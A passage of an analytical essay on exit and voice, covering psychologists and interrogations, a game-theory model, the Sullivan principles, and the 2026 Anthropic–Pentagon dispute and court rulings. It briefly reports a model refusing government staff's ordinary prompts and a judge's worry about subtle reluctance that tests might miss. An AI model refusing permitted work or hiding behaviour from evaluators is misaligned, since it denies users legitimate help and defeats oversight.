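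The effects on the professions are easier to judge. The Pentagon came to prefer psychologists, which probably brought them jobs and influence for years, but their association eventually lost the trust of people on both sides of the dispute over interrogations. After the review came out, the association ended Behnke's contract, and its chief executive, his deputy and its communications director left, according to Psychiatric News. Nadine Kaslow, a former president, apologized for "not listening to the critics". In August 2015 the council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations, nine years after the psychiatrists had done much the same. The Pentagon objected to the new policy, and some military psychologists felt abandoned. One of them writes in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *The Society for Military Psychology celebrates 75 years* of feeling "betrayed"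 by the association's continued acceptance of the review.

### What people could see at the time

The association's members could not read the private emails that contained much of the damaging evidence. But they could see in 2005 that most of the task force worked for the institution whose conduct was in question, and that the report banned torture without defining it, months after the government's narrow definition had become public. On July 6, the day after the association released the report, the *New York Times* pointed out that the report seemed to avoid explicit answers. Democracy Now! had already interviewed a journalist who had reported that psychologists were assisting an abusive process, and it held a debate on the subject that August, on the eve of the association's annual meeting.

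The people at the meeting had more evidence. Banks told them that he had already agreed on the report's main formula, "safe, legal, ethical, and effective", with his commanders. Before the meeting, Arrigo had asked whether a professional association could enforce ethics rules on secret work, and the association's president-elect had attacked her for asking. A few days after the meeting, a board member asked to add evidence that torture doesn't produce good information. Behnke resisted because the task force might not have been comfortable saying so.

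The casebook was the easiest sign to interpret because it had a deadline. About six months after the meeting, Wessells learned that nobody had started work on it, and he resigned from the task force. By then the report, which he had approved, had been the association's policy for half a year.

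## Why the ability to leave matters, and when it fails

Michael Wessells resigned from the psychologists' task force only after the American Psychological Association had his approval of the report. If he had threatened to resign during the three-day meeting, the association would have risked losing that approval. He therefore had leverage during the meeting, which is the power to obtain a concession because the other side would lose something it values if you left.

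### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with a firm, an organization or a government can leave it (exit) or try to change it by speaking up (voice). He used "loyalty" to mean an attachment that makes people more likely to speak up than to leave.

An institution learns much more from voice than from exit. Hirschman (1974) gives the example of day care, which parents demanded before anyone knew much about how to provide it well. A day-care center learns almost nothing when a parent silently moves a child elsewhere, while a parent who complains can explain what went wrong. Military AI is probably similar, since neither the agencies nor the companies have much experience of what a good system looks like.

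Exit can also remove the people who would have complained from an institution. Hirschman cites a study of rural Italy before the First World War, in which provinces with little emigration had more militant workers and more socialist voters than provinces that many people left. Differences in land ownership and farming explain much of this pattern, but emigration probably reduced conflict too. If an AI laboratory's most worried researchers resign one by one, its leaders may likewise hear fewer objections.

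### A game of objecting and leaving

Hirschman didn't work out exactly when an objection succeeds, so political scientists later built mathematical models of his idea. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006), leaders can choose policies that keep members from leaving, and members who speak up get a share of what both sides gain when nobody leaves. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) uses a simpler game between a citizen and a government, which applies equally well to a company and a defense agency.

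The game starts after the institution has taken a benefit worth 1 from the actor. For example, an agency might have ended a restriction that a company had negotiated. The actor can leave, which is worth E to it, or stay quiet, which is worth 0. It can also object, which lowers the value of its final outcome by c. The institution then either returns the benefit or ignores the objection. If it ignores the objection, the actor must leave or stay. The institution values the actor's continued cooperation at L. Both c and L are positive, but E can be negative.

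| What happens | Actor gets | Institution gets |
|---|---|---|
| Actor leaves at once | E | 1 |
| Actor stays quiet | 0 | 1 + L |
| Actor objects, institution gives way | 1 − c | L |
| Actor objects, institution ignores it, actor leaves | E − c | 1 |
| Actor objects, institution ignores it, actor stays | −c | 1 + L |

We solve the game by working backwards from the last decision. An actor whose objection has failed has already incurred c, so it leaves only if E is greater than 0. The institution can predict this. If the actor would stay anyway, ignoring the objection brings the institution 1 + L, which is always more than the L it gets by giving way. If the actor would leave, ignoring the objection brings only 1, so the institution gives way when L is greater than 1. The actor predicts this before it decides whether to object.

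Suppose E = 0.3, c = 0.2 and L = 1.5. If the institution ignored the objection, the actor would leave, because leaving would bring it 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and staying would bring it −0.2. The institution would then have 1, which is less than the 1.5 it gets by giving way, so it gives way. The actor therefore objects, because objecting brings it 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, compared with 0.3 for leaving without objecting and 0 for staying quiet.

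Suppose the institution needs the actor less, so that L = 0.6. The actor would still leave if its objection failed, but the institution prefers 1 to 0.6 and ignores the objection. The actor would get 0.1 from objecting and then leaving, and 0.3 from leaving at once, so it leaves at once. Being replaceable lowers L, because an institution with another supplier ready loses less when the first one leaves.

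In a third case, leaving would hurt the actor, so E = −0.2. After a failed objection, the actor would stay, because staying gives it −0.2 and leaving gives it −0.4. The institution therefore ignores objections however large L is, and with L = 1.5 it gets 2.5. The actor can only lose by objecting, so it stays silent.

An actor wins only if it would really leave and the institution would miss it. Clark, Golder and Golder disagree with people who treat a good outside option as power in itself. A brilliant engineer with ten job offers has no leverage over an agency that doesn't need brilliant engineers. Some actors who could win don't try. If E were 0.9 in the first case, the actor would leave at once, since winning the argument brings only 0.8. Wealthy parents who could force a public school to improve may send their children to a private school for this reason.

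The game is harsher than real negotiations in one respect, because the institution can return only everything or nothing. In the second case, both sides would do slightly better if the institution returned 0.55. The actor would get 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35 instead of the 0.3 it gets from leaving, and the institution would get 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05 instead of 1. So even an institution that could manage without a company may offer it something to stay.

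### Threats that nobody sees or nobody is sure of

Clark, Golder and Golder also let the institution decide at the start whether to take the benefit. With the numbers from the first case, the institution declines, because it would end up giving the benefit back and facing the objection as well. The actors with the most leverage may therefore never need to complain. If an agency leaves a company's restrictions alone for years, the company may have a great deal of influence, or the agency may never have wanted to do what the restrictions forbid.

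An actor that would never leave can benefit if the institution is unsure of this. Suppose the institution can't tell whether E is 0.3 or −0.2. With L = 1.5, the institution does better to give way if it thinks the actor is at least two-thirds likely to leave. An actor that would never have left can then get its way by objecting. Clark, Golder and Golder advise such actors not to reveal their position, so a company that needs an agency's contract to survive should not tell the agency that it does.

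The actor may also be unsure whether the institution would give way. In the basic game nobody objects in vain, but real people often do, in many cases because they overestimated how much the institution needed them. With E = 0.3 and c = 0.2, objecting is worth the risk if there is at least a 29 percent chance that the institution would give way. An actor who thinks the chance is lower will leave, even if objecting would have worked.

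### A penalty for leaving

The basic game has no penalty for leaving. Suppose the institution can impose a loss of 0.5 on an actor that leaves, for example by canceling its other contracts or discouraging its customers. E falls from 0.3 to −0.2, which turns the first case into the third. The institution still needs the actor as much as before, but the actor's threat to leave is no longer credible, so the institution keeps the benefit and gets 2.5 instead of 1.5. The actor stays, so the institution doesn't have to impose the penalty.

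A penalty of 0.2 would change nothing, since the actor would still prefer leaving to staying. Once the penalty reaches 0.3, the actor loses all its leverage. Because smaller penalties have no effect, an actor may not notice how close it is to that point. The institution's threat also has to be believable. Punishing a former supplier costs money and damages goodwill, which a single dispute may not justify. But it may be worthwhile if other suppliers are watching, as they were when the Pentagon penalized Anthropic in 2026.

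East Germany shows what can happen when leaving becomes easier. For decades its citizens could not leave, few protested, and most observers thought the government was stable and did not much need their support. Then Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989. East Germans began to protest in large numbers, and the government eventually opened the Berlin Wall. Clark, Golder and Golder conclude that the government had always depended on its citizens but could ignore them while they could not leave. A lack of protest inside an institution is therefore poor evidence that people agree with it, or that it could do without them.

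### How dependence grows

An actor's leverage changes as the two sides adapt to working together. Hirschman describes a firm that spends time and money teaching a supplier to make a specialized part. The firm would have to start again with any other supplier, and the supplier would lose what it had invested in this customer. Similarly, an AI company that works with a defense agency may hire staff with security clearances and build systems for classified networks, while the agency trains its analysts to use the company's model and plans operations around it.

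Some invented numbers show how this affects a dispute, with c = 0.2 throughout.

| Stage | E | L | If the agency takes the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First months | 0.5 | 0.6 | The company leaves |
| Second year | 0.3 | 1.5 | The company objects and wins |
| Fifth year | −0.1 | 3 | The company stays silent |

In the fifth year the agency needs the company more than ever, but the company gets nothing, because it has also come to need the agency. If a rival then learns to do the same work, L falls as well, and the company could not win even if it recovered its willingness to leave. A company with conditions to defend therefore can't assume its position will improve. Its best chance may come when the agency has started to rely on it and the company still has plenty of other work.

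Hirschman draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same kind of investment. Because a break would be expensive for both firms, he expects them to settle their problems by talking. He is thinking mainly of problems that both want to fix, such as a part that doesn't fit, whereas in the game one side gains what the other loses. A long relationship may therefore make it easier for a company and an agency to repair an unreliable model, but harder for the company to refuse a use that the agency wants.

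### Can having no way out make people stronger?

Critics of the game object that it treats the actor as already organized, and so leaves out how people acquire power. People who can leave easily tend to solve a problem for themselves, while those who can't have more reason to act together because they have to live with it. They have often known each other for years, and each is more likely to join a protest if they expect the others to. A sudden change for the worse can then turn a quiet group into an active one. If this is right, a group is weakest in the middle, where leaving is too hard to be a serious threat, but the best organizers still leave one at a time.

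Some evidence supports the first step of this argument. In a 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio, Black residents were more likely than white residents of similar status in similar areas to say they would respond to neighborhood problems with political action. Hirschman attributes this difference to segregated housing, which made it hard for Black residents to move. But the survey covered only what people planned to do, so it can't show whether political action worked. He also points to the American party activists who were furthest from the center and had no other party to join. They won the presidential nomination for Barry Goldwater in 1964 and George McGovern in 1972, though both candidates lost the election badly.

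The disagreement is partly about what "exit" means. Clark, Golder and Golder count any withdrawal of loyalty as exit, including a vote against the government. By that definition, a group that organizes because it can't leave has created a new way to exit. But then the game can't explain where the threat came from, which is what the critics want to know.

Google's two protests partly support both sides. In 2018 many of the employees could easily have found other jobs, and they still organized and won. The later layoffs weakened them, as the game would predict. Losing their mailing lists also weakened them, and this matters more in the critics' account.

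The critics' argument about information is stronger. In the game, the institution knows what it has taken and keeps it on purpose, so an objection can only work as a threat. A real institution may not realize that it is doing harm, and an objection could work by informing it. Hazel O'Leary decided against nuclear tests in 1993 after hearing from advisers who had nothing to threaten her with. A company may not need leverage to tell an agency that the company's model fails in bad weather, but it probably needs leverage to stop the agency from using a model that works.

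### Leon Sullivan and apartheid

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, spent ten years trying to use American companies to change South Africa, and then told them to leave. Under apartheid, the country's white government denied Black South Africans the vote and controlled where they could live and work. General Motors had invited Sullivan to join its board after activists demanded Black directors. At his first meeting, in May 1971, an Episcopal bishop proposed that the company leave South Africa. According to *Monitoring Multinationals* (Seidman 2003), Sullivan spoke in favor of the proposal, which won 1.29 percent of the votes, and the other directors snubbed him for months.

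By 1975 Sullivan had not persuaded a single company to withdraw, The Harvard Crimson reported. American managers and a few moderate Black leaders in South Africa suggested that he push for better working conditions instead. In March 1977 he released a code of conduct, the Sullivan principles, which General Motors and 11 other companies signed. The principles called for desegregated facilities, fair employment, equal pay for equal work, training for Black workers, more Black managers, and help with housing, schools and other needs outside work. At first they did not ask companies to break South African law. They also did not ask companies to recognize unions, apparently because several important companies refused to.

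Sullivan got most of his leverage from people outside the companies. After the police fired on student protesters in Soweto in 1976, American students occupied university buildings and demanded that their universities sell their shares in companies that operated in South Africa. Harvard and others decided to keep shares only in companies that were promoting reform, and they used Sullivan's code to identify them, which gave companies a strong reason to sign. By October 1981, 144 of about 350 American companies in South Africa had signed. Seidman finds no sign that any company was interested in the code without such pressure.

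The results were modest, even in the companies' own reports. Schmidt (1982), in *One Step--In the Wrong Direction*, calculated that the signatories employed only 0.7 percent of the country's African, Asian and mixed-race workers. In the 1981 report, 95 percent of the companies that responded had desegregated all their facilities, but 97 percent of managers were white. The share of supervisory trainees who were not white had fallen from 72 percent in 1979 to 42 percent. Nearly all the companies said they supported their employees' right to join a union, but in 1980 only Ford and Kellogg had signed contracts with African unions.

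The true picture may have been worse. The signatories paid the firm that graded them, Arthur D. Little, and supplied most of the data. The firm never asked South African workers or unions what they thought. The most carefully checked figures were for spending on community projects, which had reached $200 million by late 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US pullouts hurt anti-apartheid groups*.

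Critics attacked the code for different reasons. Schmidt objected mainly that American companies had never used their leverage to force fundamental change, while their investment and technology helped keep the white government in power. American companies held 44 percent of the South African market for petroleum products and 70 percent of the computer market. A 1980 law let the government order important companies to cooperate with the army during unrest and forbade them to tell their American owners. Bishop Desmond Tutu told Schmidt, "We do not want apartheid to be made more comfortable." A union federation called the code camouflage for employers. Huber (1984), by contrast, complained in the Heritage Foundation report *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* that a voluntary code had become a "bureaucratic quagmire".

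Sullivan responded by expanding his demands to include support for unions, and by 1985 the code also required companies to oppose apartheid publicly and work to end it. That year he said he would call for tough sanctions if apartheid had not ended by May 31, 1987, according to *Disinvestment the ferment grows*, a South African report from 1987. Congress wrote his principles into the Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986, which it passed over President Reagan's veto, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles*.

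Three days after the deadline, Sullivan kept his word and called on nearly 200 American companies to leave South Africa within nine months, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*. He also asked the US government for an economic embargo. He said many companies had made great strides, but "the main pillars of apartheid still remain". He had agonized over what would happen to the companies' Black workers.

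Not all the companies followed him. A council of 104 chief executives regretted his decision and promised to keep applying his principles. "We will now have to carry out the Sullivan Principles without Sullivan," said its co-chairman, Allan Murray of Mobil. The State Department also wanted the companies to stay. More than 100 companies had sold their South African subsidiaries in the 18 months before his announcement, so the announcement did not cause those departures, though his deadline may have influenced some of them.

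People also disagreed about who would suffer. The Christian Science Monitor reported that departures were already causing a financial crisis for Black anti-apartheid groups that relied on company money. Mangosuthu Buthelezi, the chief minister of KwaZulu, deeply regretted Sullivan's decision. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Leon Sullivan’s Call Strengthens the Anti-Apartheid Movement* argued that the only alternative to an international boycott was more bloodshed. A union organizer in Port Elizabeth had told Schmidt that workers were willing to lose their jobs if it would help the struggle. It was hard to know how many workers agreed, because South African law treated a call for companies to withdraw as treason.

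Sullivan probably wasn't captured, although his early shift from withdrawal to reform, a few years after he joined the board of General Motors, looks like drift. His demands later grew, and he eventually called for withdrawal again. He could have done so sooner, because the figures on trainees and managers were available in 1981, four years before he set a deadline.

The deadline also had a weakness as a threat. Only the South African government could end apartheid, so Sullivan would call on even a company that followed every principle to leave if apartheid continued. The government had little to fear from him unless companies did what he said. He could withdraw his approval from them, but they had already learned to use his code without him. Apartheid ended in the early 1990s after years of domestic protest and foreign sanctions, and nobody can say how much his departure contributed.

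### What makes a threat to leave believable

To make its threat to leave believable, an actor has to remain able to bear the losses of leaving. A company can limit how much of its revenue comes from one agency and make sure its defense staff have other work to go to. But limiting its work for an agency may also make the company less useful to that agency, which lowers L. The company can also ask for a contract that limits what the agency may do to it if the relationship ends, though a contract may not stop an agency that is willing to use other powers.

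The actor also needs to say in advance what would make it leave. *The Ethical Investor*, a 1972 book that grew out of debates at Yale about university investments, advised selling shares only after other attempts to correct a serious wrong had failed. But an insider can always think of one more thing to try. Sullivan avoided this problem by setting a date. A company could likewise set a condition that the agency it works with is able to meet, such as an outside test of a targeting system by a certain month.

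A public promise to leave can make a threat to leave credible again after a penalty has undermined it. Suppose E is −0.2 because of the penalty, and the actor would lose 0.3 in reputation if it broke its promise by staying. After a failed objection, it would get −0.4 from leaving and −0.5 from staying, so it would leave. An institution with L = 1.5 would therefore give way, and the actor would get 0.8. If the institution did not need the actor, the actor would have to leave and would get −0.4, when without the promise it could have stayed quiet and got 0. With these numbers, the promise is worth making only if the chance that the institution needs the actor is greater than one in three.

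The promise works only if the company would lose something by breaking it. Employees and customers who joined because of the company's red lines can cause that loss by leaving. The agency also has to know about the promise before it acts, because a red line known only to the company's lawyers will not change what the agency does. The company may still be wise to keep quiet about how much leaving would hurt.

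## AI companies and the Pentagon, 2024 to 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon made refusing its terms far more damaging to Anthropic than losing a contract would be. This resembled the penalty for leaving in the exit game. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuit made public much of what the two sides usually keep private. The government had to submit their negotiation emails, and Anthropic had to explain how its AI model, Claude, runs on military networks.

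### Claude on classified networks

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Starting in March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

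In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to expand the department's use of AI. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements of the same size that summer. Apart from the argument over restrictions, Anthropic's government customers had given it only positive feedback. The court found that the Pentagon had not treated the restrictions as a national security risk before the department acted against the company in 2026.

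Anthropic had less control over this work than its public statements might suggest. It limits misuse of the commercial version of Claude through training, monitoring that can sometimes block harmful activity, and a usage policy that customers agree to. On Claude Gov, the monitoring system could only record risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. The company also could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was running. The limits on military use were therefore "purely contractual", in the court's words. If an analyst had broken them, Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told it.

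Training can still make Claude refuse a task. In 2025 the commercial model would not answer certain prompts from some staff at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident did not involve the military, but the government's lawyers later cited it repeatedly.

### How the companies' rules changed

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then replaced the ban with broader wording that still forbade using its models to harm people or develop weapons but no longer ruled out other military work. In December 2024, it agreed to work with Anduril on defenses against drones. By the end of February 2026, it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, subject to some limits.

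Anthropic loosened its rules in stages too. In June 2024 it announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 its policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and Anthropic had offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. It refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which had been in every version of that policy.

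All these changes moved toward what the customer wanted, which is a reason to suspect drift. Anthropic could answer that it wrote the original rules for the general public. A ban on hacking makes sense for anonymous customers, but much less for an agency whose lawful job includes breaking into foreign networks. Anthropic would have a harder time arguing that experience had shown the rules to be unnecessary, because it could see so little of how the military used Claude.

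Competition between AI companies could have produced the same changes, so contact with the military may not be the main cause. Google also dropped its pledge on weapons in this period. But all three companies wanted defense work, so comparing them can't separate the effects of competition from those of military contact.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Under such a term, a supplier can't object to a lawful use that it considers dangerous or wrong.

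From December 4 to March 4, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. In January he wrote that the proposals came from knowing how the models fail, not from "second-guessing" the military's expertise. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

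On January 9, while these talks continued, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This probably made a compromise harder, because Michael had been bargaining over one supplier's terms, and any concession would now be an exception to the secretary's public order.

The Pentagon had practical reasons for wanting the term. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will work, and can't check a different set of rules for each supplier during an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at the December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander could reasonably take it to mean having to ask a company's permission during a war. The court found no evidence that Anthropic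 had sought any other role in operational decisions.

The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by American forces on January 3 then made the Pentagon more suspicious. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor had created "material doubts" about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The record does not show what worried the executive. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to how the military had used Claude.

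### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon or anyone affiliated with it. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let him declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

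On February 26, Amodei publicly refused, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred an aircraft manufacturer that supplies the military from using Claude even for unrelated work such as marketing.

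On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. The next morning Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The designation was based on a memorandum Michael had signed two days earlier, in which he called Anthropic hostile and the risk unacceptable.

Other agencies quickly followed the president's order. The Treasury ended its use of Anthropic's products, and the agency in charge of nuclear warheads told its teams to pause work that relied on them. Some defense contractors began switching to other AI suppliers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

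Anthropic told the courts that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in canceled contracts, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, so the losses could have been several times the value of the contract. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given in. Anthropic had described its limits as part of its founding purpose, and may have expected to lose employees and customers if it dropped them under threat.

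### The California ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts because one law lets a company sue in an ordinary trial court, while the other sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled on August 27 in the case concerning the narrower law, which Congress passed after concerns arose in 2010 about attacks on military networks. That law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the law did not allow Hegseth to order defense contractors to stop all business with the company.

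Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism. Much of her evidence came from the government's own statements. Michael had complained in his memorandum that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth called the company a danger only days after he had considered forcing it to keep supplying Claude, and Michael was still trying to sign a contract with it afterwards.

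The technical case against Anthropic had also become much weaker. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude during a war or hide "backdoors" in it. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it could not access a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people can't inspect.

The judge also held that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting. She rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) report that she entered final judgment for Anthropic and vacated the designation.

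### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

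Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. He considered this definition met because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

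Anthropic replied that it has no "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. The majority also allowed Hegseth to make a "clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor. The judges held that any mistake in giving notice did no harm, because Anthropic later made its case and Hegseth rejected it on June 3.

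Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent she argued that the verbs around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly, so she thought the law did not apply to it. The passages quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) show that she argued Anthropic did not fit the definition, although the Clearinghouse summary says she argued that it did.

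Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, shares that concern. The law's only earlier public use was in 2025 against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, and that use applied only to contracts with intelligence agencies.

### Why the courts disagreed

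The different laws explain only part of the disagreement between the two courts. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, and a company could easily fail to be an "adversary" under that law and still be "any person" under the other. But the courts also disagreed about free speech, even though the First Amendment applied to both designations and the events were the same.

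Unlike Lin, who focused on how the government explained its anger, Katsas focused on when it acted. He pointed out, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon had hired it anyway, and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 about the dangers of AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas concluded that Anthropic's refusal, not its speech, had caused the exclusion.

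Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the refusal set off the dispute, but much weaker evidence about why the government went beyond finding another supplier. Lin was reviewing a ban on all business with Anthropic and a presidential order to civilian agencies, which a disagreement over one contract clause doesn't explain well. Katsas was reviewing a narrower action, Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Both judges could be partly right if Anthropic lost the contract because of its refusal and its public criticism made the punishment harsher.

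Lin and Katsas also considered different risks. Lin asked whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the military was already running, and the evidence indicated that it could not. Katsas was more concerned about the next version. The Pentagon tests each new model before approving it, which should catch crude sabotage but is less likely to reveal a subtle reluctance that appears only in unusual situations. His worry therefore has some basis, but it applies to every company that trains an AI model.

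The D.C. Circuit was also more willing to defer to the military. In April it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital technology during an active conflict.

As a result, one designation is void and the other remains in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Hegseth's broader ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic is no longer in effect.

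On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are not many, but Henderson's dissent also gives the other judges an argument they can adopt.

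### OpenAI's agreement and the others

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the order against Anthropic and said it had secured similar red lines. The excerpts it published let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit depends on a policy the Pentagon writes, whereas Anthropic's would have applied whatever the policy said. OpenAI argues, however, that the contract fixes the rules as they stood when it was signed.

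The first version of the surveillance clause barred "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Critics pointed out that this wording might still permit a great deal of monitoring. In early March, after complaints from the public and its own staff, OpenAI announced an amendment. The new text says the Pentagon will not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and it covers personal data bought from companies, which Amodei had warned about. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate contract change before using its models. Sam Altman admitted the company had rushed the original announcement.

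The amendment is an improvement on paper because it addresses the purchase of data, which was the clearest gap in the law. But words such as "intentionally" could still allow an agency to collect information about Americans while looking for something else. A supplier would also find it very hard to prove what an analyst intended.

OpenAI says it can check compliance better than Anthropic could. Its models run only in the cloud, behind the company's own safety systems, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. If this works as described, it fixes the main weakness the California court found in Anthropic's arrangement. But a prompt filter may not be able to determine where a set of phone records came from, or whether an officer will review a target list before anyone fires. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was writing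 about a rival that had just taken his customer, which is a reason to discount his judgement somewhat, but outsiders cannot test OpenAI's claim either.

By spring most of the other large AI companies had accepted similar terms, including Google, whose limits may not bind the Pentagon. Each new agreement made Hegseth's remark about other suppliers more accurate. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, which would have protected the limits if every company had insisted on them. Companies that accept weaker wording give the Pentagon a reason to ask OpenAI to accept it too.

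### What each side gave up

The written record makes it possible to compare positions before and after.

| | Earlier position | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In 2024, allowed some government intelligence work but banned weapons and malicious hacking | Offered to drop all but two limits, and lost its Pentagon business |
| OpenAI | Until January 2024, banned military uses | Allows all lawful uses, with limits tied largely to law and Pentagon policy |
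| The Pentagon | In 2024 and 2025, used Claude under Anthropic's limits | Requires "any lawful use" language in AI contracts |

OpenAI changed its rules the most, but it did gain the surveillance amendment, which the Pentagon could have refused. The timing suggests that Anthropic helped bring this about. The Pentagon had just banned Anthropic in a dispute over surveillance and weapons, and probably wanted to show that it objected to a company having a veto, not to the limits themselves. OpenAI was also under pressure from employees who had publicly supported Anthropic. Nobody outside the talks can say how much either influence mattered.

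The Pentagon moved away from what Anthropic wanted. Hegseth was already in charge in July 2025, when the department awarded Anthropic its largest agreement with the two limits in place, so the change of administration does not fully explain the shift. The January order set a new policy for all suppliers. Anthropic's resistance may have hardened that policy, but the Pentagon had asked for the change months before the public argument began.

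It is also unclear whether the two limits ever affected what the military did. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true throughout, the Pentagon gave up nothing by accepting the limits, and removing them has not yet changed what it does. Otherwise, Anthropic's rules might have prevented something, but the company could not see enough to know.

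### Resistance, failure or overreach

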